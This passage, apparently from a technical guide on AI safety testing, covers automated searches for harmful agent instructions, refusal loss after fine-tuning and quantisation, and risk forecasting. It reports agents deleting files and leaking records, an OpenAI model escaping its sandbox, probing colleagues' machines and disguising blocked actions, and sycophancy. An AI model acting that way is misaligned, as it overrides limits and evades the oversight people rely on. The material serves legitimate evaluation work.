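The search starts from example requests that the researchers already knew were risky. It swaps clauses between the most successful ones, replaces single words, and keeps the best results. This takes about 30 queries for each new prompt. The table compares the search with random sampling on four of the nine text models.

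| Model | Harmful additions, random | Harmful additions, search | Unsafe guesses, random | Unsafe guesses, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 13.2% | 58.4% | 10.5% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 67.5% | 15.8% | 62.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.1% | 68.1% | 20.9% | 63.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.5% | 75.8% | 23.8% | 67.5% |

These models are all old now. Chen and colleagues had a language model write the benchmark's requests to sound innocent but still be able to trigger a risky answer, so even the random columns don't show everyday error rates. When people checked the replies to versions with pictures, GPT-4o's rate under search fell from 57.3% to 52.9%, and its random rate from 16.6% to 13.7%. The automatic judge had therefore overcounted, but not by enough to change the overall result.

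Requests found on GPT-4o also worked on five other models 40% to 46% of the time. This suggests the models share a tendency to add more than the user asked for, which may come from training that rewards long answers. Agents can add unwanted actions. One agent, asked to find a pair of earphones, ordered them. Another, asked to note down a doctor's appointment, also recorded the user's medication history.

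### AutoElicit

Jones and colleagues built AutoElicit, a more elaborate search, to test agents that operate a whole computer. It starts with tasks from OSWorld, a public benchmark of everyday computer work. For each task, one model describes what is on the screen, and an agent carries out the unaltered instruction to show how the task normally goes.

Another model then writes seeds. Each seed pairs a harm that could plausibly happen during the task with a slightly changed instruction that makes it more likely. The changes typically leave out a detail or a limit, or give the agent more freedom to decide. Three judge models score the harm for feasibility, plausibility and severity. They also check that the instruction resembles something a user might write, has a safe reading and contains no request for the harm. The model that wrote the seeds revises them in response, and those approved by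 a majority of the judges are kept. This process produced 361 seeds from 66 tasks and cost a few hundred dollars.

Next, an agent carries out the changed instruction. A model summarises the run from screenshots, and an evaluator decides whether the agent did anything harmful. If not, another model rewrites the instruction based on what happened. The new version must pass the realism checks before the agent sees it, and goes back for repair if it fails. The search runs for up to ten rounds per seed.

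One of the original tasks involves SSH, a program for logging in to a computer from elsewhere. The user wanted a new account with limited access. After a small change to the instruction, the agent switched on password logins for every account on the machine, which weakened security for everyone. In another case, the user wanted to e-mail students who had not paid their tuition and asked for supporting finance documents to be attached. The agent attached a record of every student's payments. A third user asked the agent to tidy a project folder before it was published. The project had no saved history, so the agent treated every file as clutter and deleted them all.

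| Agent | Operating-system seeds that led to harm | Multi-application seeds that led to harm | High or critical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% of 109 | 60.8% of 194 | 9–10% |
| Operator | 81.6% of 136 | 67.8% of 171 | 9–13% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% of 60 | 86.7% of 60 | 15% |

For Haiku and Operator, the table covers only tasks on which that agent did no harm in five runs with the original instruction. The Opus tasks were sampled at random without this filter, so Opus's higher rates don't show that the larger model is more dangerous. The evaluator graded most of the harm as low or medium severity.

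The evaluator also flagged some runs that people did not consider harmful. Three researchers checked a sample of the flagged runs and confirmed 79.5% of them as harmful. On the 30 operating-system seeds on which Haiku had done worst, the automatic success rate against Opus 4.5 was 93.3%, but human review lowered it to 56.7%. The evaluator rarely missed harm, as 49 of 50 runs it had passed were safe.

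To test whether the instructions worked on other agents, Jones and colleagues took 117 that people had confirmed as working on Haiku or Opus and ran each three times on seven more agents. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the instructions caused harm at least once. The figure for Claude 4.5 Sonnet was 41.0%, so the share of its runs that caused harm could be anywhere from 14% to 41%, depending on how many instructions caused harm once and how many did so every time. Instructions that had worked on Opus transferred better to all seven agents than those that had worked on Haiku. For a team with a small budget, this is a reason to reuse test cases that have worked on a strong agent, as with injected text.

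### Why 72.5% isn't a rate of accidents

The rate at which ordinary use ends in harm is

Σ w(x) · p(x)

where w(x) is the share of users' requests that have wording x, and p(x) is the probability that such a request ends in harm. AutoElicit measures neither quantity. Its 72.5% is the share of seeds for which at least one of up to ten wordings went wrong in at least one run. A wording counts as a success whether one user in a hundred would write it or one in ten million. The seeds are not a sample of requests either, since the judges discarded any whose possible harm seemed too mild or too unlikely.

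Some of the successes may also come from repetition, because each of the ten runs is another chance for an accident. Haiku completed five harmless runs on 58 of the 66 unaltered tasks. If all the tasks were equally risky, that would imply a chance of harm of about 2.5% per run, or 23% over ten runs. The measured rates are about three times as high, so the rewording probably accounts for most of the successes. To check whether rewording made the difference on a particular task, a tester can run the unaltered instruction as many times as the search ran altered ones.

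### Is the request still an ordinary one?

When a search selects a request because it causes a failure, that request is an adversarial perturbation. People may still write similar requests, and it is worth checking whether they do, because the finding matters much more in that case.

The search's own realism rules are not strong evidence. SecLens ranks candidates by

F = R + 0.2T − 0.1D

where R is how risky the reply is, T is how well it completes the task, and D is a penalty for requests that look suspicious, each on a scale from 1 to 5. One more point of risk adds 1 to the total. The difference between the most natural request and the most suspicious one is only 0.4, so the ranking will give up all naturalness for a slightly more dangerous reply. (The instructions for scoring D actually give the most natural cases a 5, which would reward suspicious requests. Presumably this is a slip.)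 The search is supposed to continue until it finds a request that also passes a naturalness check, but if it runs out of rounds it returns the best one it has. The risk judge's instructions even call the altered text an "adversarial modification", which hardly suggests a benign user.

AutoElicit is stricter, because every instruction must pass the realism checks before an agent runs it. But the judges are models, and their judgments agreed only moderately across 1,271 evaluations.

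People can better judge whether requests found by a search are realistic, and it takes little effort. A tester can mix these requests with real ones from the product's logs and ask support staff to pick out the artificial ones. If they can't, the wording is at least believable. The tester can then describe the task to ten people without showing them the wording, have each write their own request, and run each request several times. If several of the ten requests lead to harm, real users will probably encounter the problem. If only the search's wording does, the failure is real but probably rare.

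Someone should also read each request and write down what they expect the agent to do before learning what it did. In one of AutoElicit's successes, a user asked an agent to run a script and keep a log file up to date, and the agent set up a background program that would add to the file forever. Some readers would expect a background program and object only that it had no limit, which is a milder fault than misunderstanding the user.

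The patterns behind the successes may be more useful than any single wording. Jones and colleagues grouped several hundred successes and found that vague requests to clean up often led agents to delete too much, and that agents did not reliably preserve data or keep changes narrow unless told to. A tester can search the logs for clean-up requests, count them, and test a random sample. This sample is non-adversarial, so its failure rate applies to real clean-up requests.

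### Incidents without an outside attacker

Real accidents show which of a test's assumptions were wrong. If Summer Yue was right about why her agent deleted mail, the faulty assumption was that a small test inbox adequately represented her much larger real one. Jones and colleagues cite two more cases from social media. In 2024, Shlegeris reported damage to his system after he asked an agent whether it could log in to another computer on his network. In August 2025, a post described a coding agent that had deleted a developer's documents, chats and user data from a database. Such posts show that these accidents happen, but are poor evidence of how often or why they happen.

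OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work unattended for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model did things that none of the tests before deployment had revealed, and OpenAI suspended access to it.

In one internal OpenAI evaluation, a model had to improve a public benchmark for training small language models. It was told to post the results only to the company's internal messaging service, Slack. Instead, it followed the benchmark's documentation, which asked participants to submit results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. The sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which the model ran, should have blocked the submission, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it and got through. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already used the method in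 their own entries.

No attacker took part, and the people who wrote the documentation meant well. The evaluation relied on the sandbox being sealed. Earlier models had given no reason to doubt this, but the set-up had seemed safe partly because those models stopped trying when the sandbox blocked them. A team that tests a more persistent model should therefore test the sandbox again, even if nobody has changed it. The evaluation also assumed that the model would follow a direct instruction over a conflicting one in a file, though outdated instruction files in coding projects had already given reason to doubt this.

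In a different task, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions and tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. When a security check stopped it, it disguised what it was doing and said so in its comments to the user. The check examined one action at a time, on the assumption that a series of acceptable actions leads to an acceptable result. OpenAI replaced it with a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. The company also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, a weakness that a short test would not reveal, and trained the new model to retain them better.

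Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines under its owner's account and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to colleagues. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. The second case may not be minor, since the same command on a busy server could have interrupted other people's work. A clean replay is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because the report gives no counts and a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour.

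Incidents make good test cases because nobody had to search for them. A team could rebuild the GitHub case with a dummy copy of the outside service inside the sandbox, keep the conflict between the two instructions, and count how often the agent posts to the dummy. The team could run the test with a clear instruction, a forgotten one and a missing one. If the agent finds a way out of the sandbox, it should reach only another sealed environment.

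## Testing ordinary changes to the model

Test results apply to the version of the system the team tested, but users often get a different one. A customer may fine-tune the model by training it a little further on their own examples. Engineers may compress it, change its settings or rewrite its system prompt, and the provider may replace it with a new version. These changes are non-adversarial perturbations because nobody makes them to cause failures. Any of them can still weaken the model's refusals without changing the quality scores the team watches.

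### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to maximise

Σ log P(a_i | s_i, u_i)

where s_i is the system prompt in example i, u_i the user's message and a_i the desired reply. If every example pairs a harmless request with a helpful answer, nothing in this sum rewards the model for still refusing harmful requests. The weights that produce refusals can shift as a side effect.

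Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this on two models of the time in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They trained each model for one pass over a common public dataset, then sent it 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table gives the share that received a 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
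| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about pictures) | 0% | 18.8% |

Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. Safety consistently fell more in some categories, including malware and fraud, than in others, so an average can hide a large drop in the category that matters most to a product. Mixing 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5's rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above its starting level, and using 1,000 examples did not lower it further.

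Results on newer models differ on the size of the problem. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates of up to 85.7% after training on only 100 harmless examples, up from near zero. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary harmless data weakened two Llama 3 models and Qwen3 4B only modestly. But one of those models, Llama 3.1 8B, lost substantial safety in *RefusalGuard* (2026) after training on school mathematics problems. The papers used different training data and measures of harm. Guo and colleagues also analysed a model aligned on the Align-10k dataset, which was probably much lighter safety training than a commercial developer would give. A team therefore can't rely on published results to tell it the effect on its own model and data. Checking that the training data contain nothing harmful isn't enough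 either, because Wang and colleagues show that data which pass such a check can still do serious damage.

Guo and colleagues suggest that so little training can matter because the model still recognises the harmful request and loses only the link from recognition to refusal. They measured at each layer how strongly the model favoured words that open a refusal over words that open a compliant answer. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still rose through the layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher. Supplying a fixed refusal-style opening cut the attack success rate by 50% without any retraining, which supports their explanation. They also swapped activations between the two versions of the model and found that the final layer mattered most. This is weaker evidence, because almost no computation follows the final layer and a swap there nearly settles the next word.

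If the model still recognises harmful requests, restoring its refusals should take little training, and Guo and colleagues did so with a few safety examples. They also tried two ways of limiting the damage in advance: LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and ASAM, which steers training towards weights that small changes disrupt less. Both helped more with small datasets than with large ones. *RefusalGuard* tries to preserve the internal structure that produces refusals, and *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as forgetting and borrows methods for stopping models from forgetting earlier tasks.

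The content of the training data seems to affect safety more than the act of training does. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that safety declined only slightly when models were trained on answers they had written themselves. A customer who adds new material should expect more risk than one who only adjusts the format of answers the model already gives.

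### Rounding the weights

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory. Suppose a group of 64 weights runs from −0.30 to 0.45. Four bits can represent sixteen values, which a simple quantiser spaces evenly, 0.05 apart. A weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10, one of 0.33 becomes 0.35, and no weight moves by more than 0.025. Eight bits allow 256 values, which cuts the largest error to about 0.0015. If the largest weight in the group were 1.20, the sixteen four-bit values would be 0.10 apart, and the largest possible error would double for every weight.

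Each error is tiny, but a model contains billions of them. They matter most where the model gives different next tokens nearly equal probabilities, and a refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of the reply.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared six models of up to about 7 billion parameters with compressed copies, 51 combinations in all. In nine of them, text quality improved or fell by no more than two points, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least ten. The worst was a copy of Llama 3.2 1B made with GPTQ, a 4-bit method. It scored 8.5 points higher than the original on similarity to reference answers, but its refusal rate was 68 points lower. A team that tested quality first, and safety only if the quality results looked wrong, would have shipped it. Seven of the nine cases were among the eleven copies made with GPTQ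 or a similar method, AWQ.

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) asked whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect as quantization. The study used three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and found two clear shifts, in opposite directions. When given the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B continued into harmful content for 24.2% of requests, against 18.0% for the original. (With human labels, the increase was 19.4 points instead of 6.2, but the interval ran from 6.0 to 33.4.) On 400 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied less often than the original, 34.8% against 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

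Kaya then took the rounding error E for the whole model and built copies with weights

W + aE

for several values of a, where W is the original and a = 1 gives the real 4-bit copy. Llama's compliance fell by about 7 points per unit of a, and the estimate changed sign when a was −1. Six copies with shuffled or random errors of the same size averaged a change of about one point. Adding random noise to the weights is therefore a poor way to predict what a particular quantiser will do. At a = ½, Llama already complied 5.8 points less often, although the probability it gave to reference text had barely changed.

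The two studies conflict on AWQ copies of Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found that AWQ lowered the model's refusals by 22.7 points, while Kaya found no significant shift in how often an AWQ copy complied with jailbreaks. The studies used different prompts and, it seems, different software, which may be enough to explain the conflict if each set of rounding errors has its own effect. Both studies found that Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format, changed refusals little in the models tested. They also found little change in 8-bit copies, as Vega and colleagues had for older models.

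Some quantisation methods also train the model on example data, which combines both risks. *Q-resafe* (2025) tests such methods and proposes a patch to restore safety afterwards. A hostile publisher is a separate case. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues, who built models that behave well at full precision and badly once quantised. Anyone who downloads a model from a stranger and quantises it needs to include that attacker in the threat model.

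### Sampling settings

The model gives each possible next token i a score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model has only two possible first tokens, and the one that opens a refusal scores 3 higher than the one that opens a compliant answer. At temperature T = 1, the model begins to comply 4.7% of the time. This rate falls to 1.4% at T = 0.7, rises to 11.9% at T = 1.5, and approaches zero as T does. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens needed for their probabilities to add up to at least a chosen total. With top-p at 0.95 and T = 1, the model always refuses because the refusal token's 95.3% probability reaches the total by itself. With top-p at 0.99, both tokens are kept and the model sometimes complies.

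An engineer who raises the temperature to make a chatbot livelier can cause behaviour that no test at temperature zero would have shown. Qi and colleagues and Kaya both ran their main tests without random sampling, so their figures aren't the rates users would see in a product that uses it. The effect of temperature also depends on the model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, raising it from 0 to 0.7 always made the Llama-based models more harmful on average but made no visible difference to the Mistral-based ones.

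### Updates and serving faults

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

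The update had done well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, as one would expect of a model that flatters people. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. It now plans to measure sycophancy before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

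A deployed model's replies can also change even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software that served its Claude models in August and September of that year. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, this rose to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The second fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the third sometimes discarded the most likely next token.

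Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The small share of affected requests must also have made the faults harder to detect. At a rate of 0.8%, a test of 500 requests would include about four affected ones. Anthropic reports poorer answers rather than harmful ones, but a fault that drops the most likely token could also drop the first word of a refusal. The company now plans to run evaluations continuously on its live systems.

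System prompts change more often than weights, and a mistake in one can be much worse than a drop in quality. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that in July 2025 an update elsewhere in the code brought back obsolete instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The instructions stayed live for 16 hours. The people who made the update may not have known they were changing the prompt, so the release check for chat templates should also cover the system prompt and any other text the software adds.

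### When to retest

Running every test after every change is too expensive for most teams. Testing a paired subset costs less. The tester sends the same few hundred prompts to the old and new versions and collects several replies to each prompt, as in the clinic example. The following rule is a reasonable default.

| Change | Test before release |
|---|---|
| New model version, or any fine-tuning | Full suite |
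| Quantisation to 4 bits or fewer, including a new method with the same number of bits | Full suite |
| Quantisation to 8 bits | Paired subset |
| System prompt, temperature, top-p or reasoning effort | Paired subset, drawn from every part of the suite |
| Hardware, routing, caching or compiler | Paired subset through the live service, repeated on a schedule |

The fourth row is the most debatable. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the length of replies. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of testing had found no problem, but that a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them. The company withdrew the line and now runs a broad suite for every change to that prompt. A team that has the resources should do the same, and other teams should at least avoid choosing only the tests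 that seem related to the edit.

The subset should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, or a version that refuses everything will pass. It should also include requests on which the old version sometimes fails, because a shift shows up first in borderline cases.

To set the threshold, let b be the number of prompts on which only the new version fails, c the number on which only the old one fails, and n the total. Then

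change in failure rate = (b − c) / n

90% margin of error ≈ 1.645 · √(b + c) / n

Counting changed answers alone would raise false alarms, because Kaya's 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts without a significant change in the overall rate. Kaya's equivalence criterion is better because it requires the whole 90% interval for the change in that rate to lie within 5 points of zero. Suppose that 400 prompts give b = 23 and c = 17. The change is 1.5 points, with an interval from about −1.1 to 4.1, so the new version passes. With b = 28 and c = 12, the interval runs from 1.4 to 6.6, so the new version fails and the team should run the full suite. With only 100 prompts and the same share of changed verdicts, the margin of error exceeds 5 points, so no result could pass.

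Five points is a convention, and the team should choose its own figure before the test, based on the harm involved. Kadadekar's ten-point threshold suits a search for gross failures, but it would have missed the shift in Qwen2.5 3B. A two-point threshold suits wrong medical advice better, but it needs many more prompts. If verdicts change on a tenth of the prompts, it takes about 2,700 to bring the margin of error down to one point. For harm that nobody can undo, such as an agent deleting the only copy of a file, no percentage is small enough to ignore. After a single new failure of that kind, the tester should run the case perhaps 50 times on each version, and run the full suite if the new version fails more often.

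The team should compare each new version with the last one that passed the full suite, not with the previous release. Otherwise, with a five-point margin, five successive changes could each pass while making the product two points worse, leaving it ten points worse overall. When several changes go out together, the team should test the combined release, since OpenAI's changes had looked fine individually. If a provider can update a hosted model without notice, the customer should pin the version where the provider allows it. Otherwise, the customer should run the subset every week and compare the replies with those saved from the version that passed.

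## From test results to deployment risk

A version that passes every test can still fail thousands of times a day if enough people use it. To estimate how often, a team has to combine the test results with the number of requests the product receives and some idea of who sends them.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 requests at random from a product's traffic and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%. For n tests,

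(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 1,000 tests the bound is about 0.3%, which at a million requests a day means 3,000 failures daily. The test can't rule out that many, though the real number could be zero. Bringing the bound down to one failure a day would take about three million tests without a failure. (The 0.37% given earlier for 1,000 clean tests is the top of a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one.)

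A handful of failures also leaves a wide range of plausible error rates. If the e-mail assistant gets 2 of 1,000 sampled threads wrong, the exact 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from 0.02% to 0.72%. At 50,000 summaries a week, that is between 12 and 360 bad summaries.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and that the judge catches every failure. If the 1,000 tests are 50 requests in 20 wordings each, and the wordings of each request tend to pass or fail together, the tests give little more information than 50 independent ones, and the bound rises to nearly 6%. A judge that misses 23.6% of failures, as Timm and colleagues' did, raises the bound for 1,000 independent tests from 0.30% to 0.39%.

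Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind about a model. Kaur compares a harm rate p with half that rate and calculates how much less likely a clean result is under the higher one:

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model fails on none of them, the odds that its failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise about 14-fold. The odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise only 1.3-fold. A tenfold rise takes 458 prompts without a failure in the first case and about 4,600 in the second. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

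The same calculation applies to an attack campaign. Suppose a campaign would beat 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. If it would beat 90% of both, its failure is no evidence either way. Kaur made up these percentages as an illustration, and measuring them for a real campaign would require models already known to be safe or unsafe.

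### Hostile and ordinary requests on one scale

The expected harm from any source of failure is

number of requests × failure rate × harm per failure

Suppose that 10 of a million requests are hostile and succeed half the time, while the rest fail once in 10,000.

| Source | Requests | Failure rate | Failures | Total harm if all failures are equally bad | Total harm if a hostile success is 50 times worse |
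|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile users | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 | 250 |
| Everyone else | 999,990 | 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Ordinary use causes twenty times as many failures as attacks do, so it does more harm unless a successful attack is more than twenty times as bad as an ordinary failure. A team seldom knows how severe each failure is, but it can often tell whether the ratio is above or below twenty. A rude reply is about equally bad whoever prompted it. A missing date in a summary might waste an hour of someone's time, whereas a person who follows a scammer's link could lose their savings.

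Attackers also repeat prompts that work. An attacker who finds a prompt that causes a failure half the time and sends it another 1,000 times adds about 500 failures, five times as many as all the ordinary users in the table cause. Ordinary users have no reason to repeat a request because it made the system fail, so the failures they cause grow mostly with traffic.

The failure rates have to come from suitable tests. The 72.5% from AutoElicit and the 67.5% from SecLens don't belong in the row for ordinary users, since a search selected those requests because they caused trouble. The number of hostile requests is harder to estimate because a filter counts only the attacks it recognises, so it is better to try several values and see whether the ranking changes.

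Measured rates for ordinary traffic are rare, but OpenAI has published some. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had a model grade replies that GPT-5.4 gave to ChatGPT users. Per 100,000 replies, the grader flagged about 110 for sexual content that OpenAI disallows, 63 for harassment, 16 for violent wrongdoing and 4 for self-harm. At a million replies a day, the self-harm rate would mean about 37 failures daily. These figures don't separate hostile users from benign ones, so a team with similar data would have to read a sample of the flagged conversations to divide them between the two rows.

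### Predicting what more attempts would achieve

A test that allows 100 attempts per harmful request may badly underestimate an attacker who makes 1,000. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the larger figure from the smaller. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The success rate after N attempts is then roughly

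ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/N)^α

where n is the number of attempts in the test and α comes from how the successes spread across requests. If 40% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 70% should succeed within 1,000. In their experiments such predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for a simpler method.

The Beta assumption can fail. *Depth, Not Breadth* tried a modified version of the method, which fitted poorly because success rates varied so much across requests. *Escaping Alignment* found that success does not follow one fixed power law as attempts increase, and that the hardest prompts in a small test set strongly affect the fit. If the test set is large, it therefore seems reasonable to predict results for ten times as many attempts as were tested, but not for a thousand times as many.

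### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A deployment also brings new queries, some of them riskier than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a 2025 paper from Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, forecasts how risky the worst of them will be. It uses each test query's elicitation probability, which is more informative than a pass or a fail. Two queries may both have produced only safe replies in the test, but one with a probability of 1 in 100 is a much stronger warning than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

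The method converts each query's elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

with natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score. For example, p = 0.01% gives −2.22 and p = 50% gives 0.37. The two logarithms stretch the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so a straight line drawn through the scores can never predict a probability above 100%.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line at high scores:

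log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The tester takes the ten highest scores in the test set and fits a and b by least squares. To find the score Q that one query in n exceeds, set S equal to 1/n:

−log n = aQ + b, so Q = −(log n + b) / a

The corresponding elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−Q)). The paper's equation 5 has log n − b, but this derivation gives log n + b, so the paper's minus sign appears to be a mistake.

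Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The scores at these points are −2.22 and −1.93, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds about 0.29. (A real fit would use ten scores, not two.)

| Queries | Score that one query exceeds | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
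| 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% |

The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore have about a 2.1% chance of producing the behaviour each time someone sends it. Multiplying the probability by ten at every step would give 10%. With the sign as printed, the equation would give 98.6%.

For a harm that must never happen, the more useful quantity is the aggregate risk. If users send each of n queries once, it is

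1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

To estimate the chance of at least one failure across n queries, Jones, Tong and colleagues draw n failure probabilities at random, using the test results where the test covers them and the fitted line beyond that. In the worked example, the riskiest 1% of the 100,000 queries should cause about 0.5 failures in total. The chance of at least one failure among them is therefore roughly 40%, even though the worst query fails only 2% of the time. The other 99,000 queries add to the risk, and could easily contribute more than the riskiest thousand.

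### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each substance, and the researchers measured how likely four other Claude models were to reply with one fixed sentence of harmful information. They used a fixed sentence because calculating its probability takes little computation, whereas counting every harmful reply requires repeated sampling.

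When the worst of 90,000 queries was forecast from a test of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, the share was 72%. The straight-line forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, were too low 72% of the time. A team deciding on a release should usually prefer a method that errs on the high side, because a forecast that is too low can lead it to release an unsafe product.

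The average error in the worst-query forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms, but a tiny probability matters once millions of people use the product. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

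A smaller experiment came closer to what a tester wants to know. The researchers sampled many replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

The method can also forecast failures without an attacker. Jones, Tong and colleagues had a model write 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. For each prompt, they measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the misaligned answer to questions about topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal model. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points, respectively, on questions where no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned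 answer more likely than not, the cases where a forecast would be most useful. The questions were also multiple-choice, and the model might act differently in a real job.

### When deployment differs from the test

All these experiments drew the test queries and the simulated deployment from the same pool. Real users may send different queries from the ones in the test, and a small group of these queries can change the result. Suppose 0.1% of deployment queries come from people using the product in a new way, and these queries cause harm 1% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 37% chance of including none of them. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, they would cause about one failure, twice as many as the riskiest 1% of queries caused in the worked example.

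Traffic also changes while a product is in use. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. Jones, Tong and colleagues suggest running their forecast on live traffic, so that a team can refit the line as the queries change.

Rewording a harmful request can greatly change the chance that a model gives a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had Grok 3 write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25. This example is extreme, but the harm probabilities of other requests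 also changed by several powers of ten. A test set with one wording per request may contain none of the wordings that cause most of the risk.

Attackers who adapt are a more serious problem. They choose each query in response to the last reply, so their tenth may be more dangerous than any of 100,000 queries drawn independently. The attacks tuned to published defences show how effective this can be. The forecast is a better guide to the risk from many people who each try one prompt. Testers can partly account for adaptive attackers by treating a whole attack campaign as a single query, running several hundred campaigns, and forecasting from how often each succeeds. This takes a lot of resources, and it covers only attackers who use methods similar to those tested.

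### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

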